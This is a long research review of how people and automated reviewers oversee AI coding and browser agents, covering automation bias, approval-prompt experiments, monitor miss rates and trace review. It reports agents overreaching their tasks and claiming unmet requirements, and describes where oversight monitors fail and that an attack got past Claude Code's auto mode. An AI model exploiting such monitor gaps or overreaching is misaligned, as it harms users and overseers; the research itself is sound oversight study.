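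In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first without AI help. Two weeks later, the same experts saw the same images again with an AI model's estimate. The model made its own errors, with accurate estimates on about half of the images and badly wrong ones on many of the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a cut-off that matters for DNA sequencing.

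In 38 of 560 aided assessments, or about 7%, experts changed a correct first estimate to a wrong one in line with a wrong prediction from the model. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates between 6% and 11%. The 560 assessments include those in which the model was right or the expert's first estimate was already wrong, so this kind of error was not possible in all of them. Where the expert was right at first and the model was wrong, the rate must be higher than 7%.

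In another 29 cases, good advice corrected a wrong estimate. The experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they had the model's help, but following the model did slightly more harm than good around the 25% cut-off, where the decision depends on the estimate.

No group made both estimates without the AI, so there is some doubt about what caused the 38 reversals. People sometimes judge the same image differently two weeks later, which may explain some of them. But the experts' estimates moved systematically towards the AI's. In a statistical model of the final estimate, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. An expert who first said 20% and then saw a prediction of 40% would end up near 29%, on the other side of the cut-off.

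The attentional account stresses competing tasks, so it does not easily explain automation bias in these pathologists, who had only one task at a time. Rosbach and colleagues cite other single-task experiments that found the bias, and suggest that the difficulty of checking the advice may also matter. Counting every cell in a tissue image is impractical in routine work, and reading every script that a command will run may be too.

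### Time pressure, experience and accountability

Experiments conflict on whether time pressure increases automation bias, as it should if checking takes effort. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts ten seconds for half of the images. Wrong predictions overturned correct estimates equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times out of 280. But the errors were larger under the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points from the true value compared with 19 points without it, and the experts moved further towards the model overall. With only 19 cases in each condition, a moderate difference in frequency could easily have gone unnoticed. Of the earlier experiments they cite, some found more reliance on automation when time was short and others found less. Most pressure on reviewers comes from long queues, which differ from a countdown.

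Experience seems to help a little in medicine. More experienced pathologists relied on the model less, and the planted errors reduced experienced radiologists' accuracy less, though still by a great deal. In aviation, however, Mosier's group found that more experienced pilots made more omission errors. Search experiments show no dependable advantage for professionals. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, expertise did not reliably change how far the threshold moved when targets became rare.

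One possible explanation is that people with more experience are better at judging the case in front of them but have also learned how seldom the aid is wrong. A pathologist's skill at reading tissue directly helps them spot a bad estimate, whereas a pilot may mainly learn from thousands of uneventful hours that the system can be trusted. Programmers gain both kinds of experience with a coding agent, so the most practised users may not be the most careful reviewers.

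Confidence is also a poor guide, because the pathologists were more confident with the model's help than without it, and those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more.

The evidence on accountability is similarly split. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who reported feeling accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This was a post hoc finding, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), an experiment with students by the same group, found that making participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions did reduce errors. Imposed accountability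 may have had no significant effect on the pilots because professionals already feel as responsible as an experimenter can make them.

Some of the pilots also remembered seeing cues that had not been there, which is a reason to distrust even honest reviewers' accounts of what they checked.

### Whether reliance is a mistake

Some researchers object to calling any of this a bias, because they consider it sensible to rely on an aid that is nearly always right. Checking takes time and attention, and a person who accepts the aid's advice will do better overall despite making some errors that a full check would have prevented. Counting only the cases in which the aid was wrong makes any amount of reliance look bad.

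The pathology results lend this some support. Rosbach and colleagues cite a standard by which a person should normally give about half of the weight to good, independent advice. People usually give it about 30%, but the experts gave it 44%, which is closer to the standard.

In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid got about 94% of the 88 ordinary events right, against 82% for students without it. Subtracting these from the overall totals gives scores on the 12 events where the aid failed of about 47% for the aided students and 99% for the unaided. As a rough estimate from these rates, the aid would improve the total score until it failed on about one event in five, assuming students relied on it just as much when it failed more often. In the experiment it failed on about one in eight, so relying on it raised the total score.

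But that calculation counts every error equally. At the failure rate in the experiment, the aid does net harm once an error on a failed event is about 1.8 times as serious as an error on an ordinary one. The two errors may well be equally serious for a gauge in a student simulator, but they usually aren't for an agent's command, because the rare failure is the deletion or the leaked credential that the gate exists to stop.

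The students also probably weren't weighing the trade-offs so carefully. They believed that nearly a fifth of the aid's instructions were wrong and knew that the gauges on the same screen were always right, yet they still followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions. Skitka's experiment can't rule out that this was rational, however, because students working for course credit may have had little to lose by being wrong.

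Whichever side of this dispute is right, an organisation should not count on a reviewer with a low catch rate to stop the exceptional command. The dispute does affect the remedy. More training might help a careless reviewer, but one who is sensibly saving effort needs checks that take less effort, or fewer things to check.

### From advice to permission

None of these experiments asked people to let a machine act. The pathologist forms a judgement and sees a number from the model alongside it. At an approval prompt, the programmer often has no first judgement and has to find a reason to object to what the agent has proposed. This could increase automation bias, since reviewers have no estimate of their own to rely on. It could also make them warier, because approval immediately affects their own files.

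Approval prompts look harder than the tasks in these experiments in two other ways. Skitka's students had accurate gauges to check against, whereas a programmer looking at "python3 setup.py" has nothing on the screen that contradicts the agent's description. Participants searching for a T knew what to look for, but nobody can show a programmer what overreach looks like, because it depends on what the user wanted.

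Errors were also far more common in the experiments than they are likely to be in ordinary agent work. The flight aid failed 12 times in 100, and in most of the rare-target studies, targets were no rarer than one display in 50. If people's thresholds for reporting a target keep rising as targets become rarer, laboratory catch rates will overstate how well a reviewer catches the errors of an agent that seldom makes them. The figures of 65% of wrong instructions followed and 7% of assessments spoiled are specific to the tasks studied and shouldn't be used as estimates for approval prompts.

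## Experiments in which people approve agent actions one at a time

Several experiments published in 2026 measured how often people catch harmful actions at approval prompts. Catch rates ranged from about 14% to 76%. The experiments differed in what reviewers knew beforehand, how often harmful actions appeared and what the prompt displayed, which may explain much of the variation.

### One dangerous command in a working session

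The largest controlled study comes from Anthropic, which published it in August with the announcement that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

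The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but only a small part of the overall result, because testers missed about 83% even early on. A long run of harmless prompts may also have taught testers to expect another, which would raise their threshold for blocking a command without tiring them. And if only people who clicked quickly reached 50 prompts, the late group would have contained more careless reviewers from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random.

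Anthropic also reported that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the automated reviewer allowed.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated reviewer blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Automated reviewer allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A team that already used the automated reviewer would gain very little by adding these testers. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, or about 5%. Blocking every command that either the testers or the reviewer rejected would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

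If people's misses had been unrelated to the automated reviewer's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. Chance alone would seldom produce a shortfall that large, so the commands the automated reviewer missed were probably harder for people too. This is less certain than this calculation makes it look, because Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, and a few hard ones could account for most of the 116.

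The calculation also applies only to people who see every prompt and don't know what the automated reviewer decided. People who see only the doubtful prompts might read them more carefully, but the study didn't test that.

Anthropic sells the automated reviewer that performed best in this comparison. The testers' own files were not at risk, which may have made them more careless than a programmer at work. Anthropic gives no examples of the commands it considered clearly dangerous. The testers' background is also a little unclear, since the post calls them professional testers and the caption on its chart, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, calls them paid developers.

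A more serious gap is that Anthropic published no false-block rate for the testers. The study therefore shows that they let most dangerous commands through, but not how well they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they refused 1% of ordinary prompts, their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.2. If they refused 3%, as Claude Code users do in ordinary work, it was about 0.8. If they refused 13.6%, the same rate at which they refused dangerous commands, it was zero.

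### Overreach in everyday tasks

In a smaller experiment that recorded both kinds of error, Yan (2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Yan preregistered the study, publicly fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data.

The analysis covers 113 participants, who all supervised the same 18 actions, which included sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing the trip plans. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. The prompts described each action in plain language, and no real accounts were involved.

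Yan compared three ways of giving permission. In the first group, 34 participants allowed or denied every action. In the second, a language model had already allowed eight required actions, and 44 participants decided on the remaining ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. In the third, 35 participants wrote rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Each rule could allow such actions, forbid them or make the assistant ask each time.

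Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions. Their false-block rate was therefore 5.9%, and treating the whole group as one reviewer gives

d′ = z(0.596) − z(0.059) ≈ 0.24 + 1.56 = 1.8

The value of c is about 0.7, a moderate lean towards approval.

The average combines very different approval rates for the seven actions. In this group, 88% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. About a third approved each of the other five actions. Leaving out the airport call raises the catch rate from about 60% to 68%.

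Participants almost certainly understood a prompt about calling the airport. They may have noticed that nobody had asked for the call and still thought it useful. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, whether or not the participant would have welcomed it. Some of the approvals are therefore disagreements with Yan's labels, so the 59.6% does not measure detection alone.

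### Rules that ask again

Participants who wrote their own rules blocked 97 of 245 cases of overreach, or about 40%. After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimated that this rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of participants who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the language model. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

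The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Even for private information, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". Both of the private-information actions were overreach, so forbidding them would not have blocked any legitimate action, though participants couldn't know that in advance.

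The "ask" rules sent 199 of the 245 cases of overreach back to the participants, who approved 133. The "allow" rules let another 15 run, and the "never" rules stopped 31. Before the simulated day began, participants had also answered questions about some of the same actions. In 56 cases, a participant had said the assistant should never take an action, and was then asked to approve it under an "ask" rule. Participants approved 24 of the 56.

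Yan assigned the first participants to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone to bring its size closer to the others. These later recruits, who might have been unusually permissive, don't explain the result. Among the 94 analysed participants from the original random assignment, 16 of whom wrote rules, the rules group blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the group that approved each action.

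Participants in the rules group also approved a larger share of the overreach they saw at a prompt, 67% compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already taken care of safety. Yan's data can't show whether this happened, and participants in all three groups reported high control.

### Fewer prompts, no better blocking

Both alternatives reduced the number of prompts and increased the share that involved overreach. In theory, this should have made participants more willing to refuse.

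| | Prompts per person | Overreach as a share of prompts | Overreach refused at the prompt | All overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 18.0 | 39% | 60% | 60% |
| Language model screens first | 10.0 | 70% | 54% | 54% |
| User-written rules | 10.9 | 52% | 33% | 40% |

When the language model screened first, participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds when they decided on everything. Despite the extra time, they blocked slightly less overreach, although the 6-point gap is small for groups of this size.

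Participants probably didn't have time to get tired. They finished in about 11 minutes on average and saw at most 18 prompts, whereas the lowest catch rate in Anthropic's study came after 50 prompts. An experiment this short can't show whether a shorter queue would help someone who has been approving commands all day.

Participants also had little chance to learn that most of the remaining prompts involved overreach, because nobody told them which actions went too far. They knew the assistant would ask only about actions it was unsure of, but that didn't make them noticeably stricter.

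The screening also removed the easy cases. The three required actions that still needed approval were moving a promotional email to the bin, paying for the airport ride and deleting a duplicate file. Like several of the overreach actions, they involve spending or deleting. Participants refused these required actions about 11% of the time, nearly twice the false-block rate in the group that saw all 11 required actions. This is consistent with the concern that filtering leaves reviewers with fewer but harder decisions.

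### A browser game full of threats

Programmers did better in a browser game that warned them beforehand that some commands were dangerous. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught 66% of them.

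| Type of threat | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Obvious destruction, such as deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system, such as a new scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored credentials | 35.0% |

Players missed commands that could expose credentials about three times as often as obviously destructive ones. The command they missed most often ran a project script with an ordinary name. Players approved it 64.7% of the time, although the log directly above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside server. They either did not read the log or did not connect it with the command.

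Over a third of players (35.2%) caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while refusing no more than one in five safe commands. Players refused some safe commands that looked alarming, including 45% of requests to clear old build files and 59% of requests to fetch packages from a company's internal server. The site doesn't give the overall false-block rate needed to calculate d′.

A few of the labels are open to dispute. Players split almost evenly over a command that reads a settings file where some programmers keep passwords. The game counted approval as a mistake, but it would have been harmless for the many programmers who keep nothing secret there. The players also chose to take part, many probably after seeing the game on the technology forum Hacker News, and some may have played repeatedly.

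### How 66% and 13.6% can both be true

The game's players knew they were looking for threats and lost points for approving them, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task and had no warning about threats. A third of the game's commands were dangerous, but the testers saw only one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 prompts.

Both differences would affect the reviewer's threshold for blocking, and a change in threshold alone is enough to produce the gap. For example, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 and a low threshold could catch 66% of harmful commands while blocking about 14% of harmless ones. With a higher threshold, the same reviewer would catch 13.6% of harmful commands and block only about 0.5% of harmless ones. Without overall false-block rates from either source, nobody can confirm this explanation.

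The mix of commands doesn't help explain the gap. Anthropic calls all of its commands clearly dangerous, and players in the game caught 88% of the obviously destructive ones. Comparing only those commands would widen the gap, unless Anthropic and the game's author disagree about what is obvious. The participants also differed. Volunteers who enjoy a game about computer security probably know and care more about threats than people paid to complete a coding session.

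Anthropic's set-up is closer to ordinary work in the ways that matter most for the threshold, because programmers normally get no warning and harmful commands are uncommon. But 13.6% is an uncertain estimate for programmers working on their own projects. They have more to lose than the testers did, which should make them more careful, but they may see thousands of harmless prompts before a dangerous one.

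### Showing what an action will do

A tool can give its users better information, even though it can't warn them before each harmful action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws on 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to make a sound decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether prompts that explain consequences work better.

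The researchers were interested in actions that look harmless on their own. For example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks normal, so only the file's history shows that it contains more than the totals.

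Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Twenty people saw a short description of the action, 20 saw its exact details, and 20 saw the user's original instructions with a full log of the agent's steps. The remaining 20 saw the same facts as in the log, but with the relevant steps linked and a sentence describing their combined effect, such as that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The sentence didn't indicate whether this broke the user's instructions. The d′ values below are calculated from each group's pooled decisions.

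| What the prompt displayed | Catch rate | False-block rate | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 16 s |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 23 s |
| Instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 39 s |
| Instructions and stated consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 33 s |

Reviewers with more information distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones better and were also more willing to refuse. Their threshold for refusing, c, falls from about 0.75 in the first row to about 0.19 in the last. If c had stayed at 0.75, the gain in sensitivity would have raised the catch rate only to about 55%. The rest of the improvement comes from the lower threshold, which also led reviewers to refuse more harmless requests.

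Most of the gain came from giving people the facts at all. The group shown the log approved 32.5% of harmful requests, and the group given an extra sentence stating the consequence approved 24.2%. After adjustment the difference was 7.9 points, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the extra sentence may have had no effect. The sentence didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30.

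These results also depend on the stated consequence being correct. When Hossain and colleagues tested the software that finds such consequences, it detected 107 of 120 violations and raised 5 false alerts on 120 harmless cases. They didn't test what people do when the statement is wrong or leaves something out. A reviewer who relies on the statement may miss the violations it gets wrong or leaves out, as the students in Skitka's experiment missed events that their aid didn't announce.

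Letting the software block actions without a human decision prevented much of the harm. One agent carried out a forbidden action in 52 of 120 test runs without blocking and in 6 with it, while the number of harmless tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100.

### The automated reviewer's own errors

The failure rate of automated reviewers now matters to most users of Claude Code. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) states that, from version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and in one popular code editor start in auto mode on every plan unless the user's settings specify another mode.

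In Anthropic's first report on auto mode, in March, the automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach from the company's own sessions. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overreach could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases also included only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

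The 17% miss rate depends partly on the choice of threshold. A fast first check missed only 6.6% of the overreach but blocked 8.5% of ordinary tool calls. A slower second check re-examines whatever the first one flags. This removes nearly all the false blocks but also lets through some of the overreach that the first check caught.

Later tests used other sets of actions, so their miss rates don't show whether the reviewer has improved since March. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the drop came from attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic, but the reviewer also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a separate set that Anthropic never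 saw. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the work as a pilot for developing ways to test such monitors.

Anthropic also paid a company called Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models in auto mode. We can learn little from this about the reviewer, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without one. In the same test, attacks on an OpenAI model succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access to the computer and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automated reviewer.

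OpenAI reports that, in a sample of its own staff's work, this reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests to leave the sandbox. This approval rate doesn't measure detection, which OpenAI tested separately with artificial cases because its own traffic contains too few dangerous ones.

Independent tests on harder cases have produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the exact target, scope or risk was not. Among the actions that reached the automated reviewer, it blocked 29.7% of those that went too far and 31.9% of those that didn't, a d′ of about zero. Over a third of all the actions never reached the reviewer, because auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project without review. Including those actions raises the miss rate from 70.3% to 81.0%.

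Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose ambiguous tasks. The result dates from April and applies to an early version. But overreach often begins with an ambiguous request, as when a programmer asks an agent to clean up old branches, so users may most need the reviewer to work in these cases.

Missing information also hampers automated reviewers, much as it does people. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 dangerous tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites the user's files. They paired each task with a safe twin that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. A reviewer that sees only the request and the command cannot tell the two apart. One model they tested blocked 8.8% of the dangerous commands and 8.8% of the safe ones.

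Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode on these tasks, using an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's as the reviewer. The agent caused harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% when nothing reviewed its commands. Because they changed the model, the results reflect auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic ships.

Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, first runs each command in a sealed environment. It then gives an automated reviewer a short report of the files that changed and the connections the command attempted, and undoes everything if the reviewer blocks the command. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 1.0% of the safe tasks, which gives a d′ of about 3.3. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the safe tasks. Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and this set of tasks, and none of the tasks includes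 an attacker who tries to deceive the reviewer. They didn't test the reports on human reviewers, who might benefit from them too.

### Replies to Anthropic's comparison

Willison accepted most of the case for auto mode when Anthropic published its August study. He agreed that people who must constantly approve actions will stop reading them, but he noted that the automated reviewer still let through 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent evidence on prompt injection. Later that month, a security researcher reported an attack that got past auto mode in most of a small number of attempts. Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) and Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* both describe the attack, which was not among the scenarios Trajectory Labs had tested.

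Willison's preferred defence is to run agents where they can't reach anything whose loss or exposure would matter. The creator of the browser game on scalex.dev also welcomed the new default but argued for better sandboxes and fewer permissions.

In March, Anthropic wrote that someone who carefully approves every action might be worse off switching to auto mode, and in August it still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. Its study of 1,053 testers can't show how well such reviewers would do, because the testers were protecting nothing of their own and had no reason to expect a dangerous command.

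## Experiments on supervising plans, running agents and finished work

Planning the work with an agent seems to prevent problems more reliably than it helps people correct them. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents that operate a computer, in a live web environment. They compared four oversight strategies that differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they stayed involved.

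Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, which lowered the number of harmful attempts in the accounting identity. The catch rate, meaning participants' success at intervening once a problematic action was visible, did not improve to the same extent.

This doesn't rule out that planning makes people better at intervening. A strategy that prevents most problems also leaves few chances to measure how people respond to them. If participants stopped 20 of 40 problematic actions under one strategy and 5 of 10 under another, both rates would be 50%, but the 95% confidence intervals would be 34% to 66% and 19% to 81%. With intervals this wide, an experiment could miss even a large difference in ability. The problems that remain after planning may also be harder. For example, someone planning a purchase can choose the shop without knowing that its checkout page will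 have a misleading tick box.

Chen and colleagues found that no strategy was best on every subjective measure. Their participants' accounts suggest that, besides having the controls to intervene, people had to recognise while the agent was working that a risky moment needed their judgement.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that, besides planning, developers supervise an agent by setting limits beforehand, monitoring it as it runs and reviewing its output afterwards. Other experiments have tested monitoring and review, mostly with problems the researchers chose in advance.

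### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Dark patterns are interface designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked consent box for sharing personal data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each containing one of 16 dark patterns. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on the other eight. Nobody told them that the study was about manipulation.

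Participants supervised recordings of Operator, not a live agent. They could pause the video. Skipping it counted as disagreeing with the agent, and letting it continue counted as approval. The experiment therefore tested whether people would stop an agent, but not whether they could correct its work.

Averaged over the 16 patterns, participants avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their published rates show that participants did better when supervising on only ten patterns. They did worse on two, and avoided the other four 100% of the time in both conditions. Each rate is based on only about 11 people.

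The agent accounts for some of the improvement. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If it behaved the same way in the recordings, a supervisor could avoid those 11 just by letting the video play. Supervisors avoided those 11 patterns 98% of the time, compared with 90% for people working alone.

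The results are more informative about the supervisors for the five patterns on which Operator asked for help. Supervisors avoided 54% of those manipulations, compared with 33% for people working alone. Being asked may have made them stop and think, but they still fell for nearly half, even with the agent waiting for an answer.

Participants often avoided a manipulation without identifying it. They stopped tasks when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This protects the user, but it looks more like a greater readiness to stop the agent than a better ability to recognise manipulation. Every site contained a dark pattern, so the experiment can't show how often participants would have stopped harmless tasks for similar reasons.

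When asked whether they had noticed a manipulation, participants answered "no" 66% of the time when supervising an agent and 59% when working alone. An agent that avoids a dark pattern leaves its supervisor less to notice, which could explain some of the difference. Participants also described looking only at what the agent was working on. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one said of the products on a page.

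Following the agent also took effort. The screen showed Operator's written plan beside its actions, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made its choices. In Skitka's flight experiment, other tasks competed for people's attention, whereas here watching the agent drew their attention away from the page it was using.

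### Reading the record of a finished run

People who review a run after it ends don't have to keep up with the agent. Many tools give them a trace, a record of the agent's steps, stated reasons and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of traces from Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

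In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer.

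The second study tried three shorter ways of presenting a finished run:

- a flowchart of the agent's steps
- a written summary with links to screenshots
- a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions

When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the checklist. The researchers used different tasks for each design, with only two wrong answers per design, so differences in task difficulty could explain the ranking. The participants' reasons are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is right because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

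For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that linked a checklist to the full trace, and compared it with the ordinary trace. Each participant judged two right and two wrong answers with each display, and could check them on the web. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
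| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants stopped rejecting right answers. They caught 54% of the wrong ones with either display. With 24 wrong answers per display, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 74%, so the study could have missed a moderate improvement. The time saving is also uncertain, since its confidence interval includes zero.

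The rise in confidence is the more worrying result, although its interval only just excludes zero. A reviewer who feels sure of a wrong answer is probably less likely to come back to it than one who accepts it with some doubt.

The checklist may have caused some of this confidence. The researchers wrote its entries by hand from the agent's own account in the trace, so a requirement got a green tick whenever the agent reported meeting it, even if it hadn't. The display therefore made the agent's evidence easier to find but added no evidence from other sources. Many participants gathered their own evidence by redoing the task in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday use.

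### Defects that pass the tests

Programmers can check an agent's work more independently, because they can run the code. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, visibly failed the automatic checks in another, and had a silent defect in the third, meaning that it was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

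One silent defect was in code that kept a running total of a member's charges. The code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each participant got.

| Outcome | Tasks |
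|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants did some checking in all but a few of the 43 failures. In 28 of them, they made extra checks that did not reveal the defect and perhaps could not have. Some handed the checking back to the agent, asking it to deal with unusual cases or to write the tests. A second review by the same agent may add little, because the agent can repeat the misunderstanding that caused the defect.

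Only four failures were failures to correct a known problem. In nearly all the others, the participant never saw the evidence, and in a few, the participant saw it but misunderstood it. An approval button at the end would not have helped in any of these cases, because the participants believed the code was correct. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

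The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose with their Python skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The share fixed also varied by task, from 8% on one to 75% on another, so the overall 39% is specific to the defects used.

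### What changed in the second round

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). About 92% of tasks in both rounds included some check beyond the automatic ones, but these checks exposed the defect more often in the second round (57% of tasks, up from 42%). Participants also recognised the defect more often (54%, up from 31%).

Participants who had evidence of the defect in front of them also recognised it more often in the second round, in 19 of 20 tasks compared with 11 of 15 in the first. After allowing for differences between tasks, the improvements in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant, but the improvement in producing evidence was not.

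Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. One participant, who had expected to pass all three but failed one, suspected a trap and tested more thoroughly afterwards. Others may just have learned how the tasks worked. Every group received this feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice.

This feedback mainly exposed false confidence, because a third of the tasks had silent defects and participants had missed most of them. Feedback in the rare-target searches had mostly confirmed that a "no" was right. Ordinary work has fewer defects, and they are often discovered late, so people are unlikely to learn the same lesson as quickly from it.

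Even this lesson didn't make participants less confident. Their average confidence on tasks with silent defects went from 4.17 to 4.09, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a task that had failed the checks, participants fixed it 12 times out of 24. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it once out of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks differed, so the comparison needs repeating with a larger group. If one success is enough to restore trust, an occasional obvious failure will do little to help people catch the next rare defect.

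Participants who fixed a silent defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't. The extra time includes making the repair as well as any more careful checking. Those who fixed a defect also spent a larger share of the task without typing, 62% against 43%, possibly because they were reading or thinking. A manager who judged reviewers by their visible activity could therefore reward those who leave defects unfixed.

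### Warnings about compromised agents

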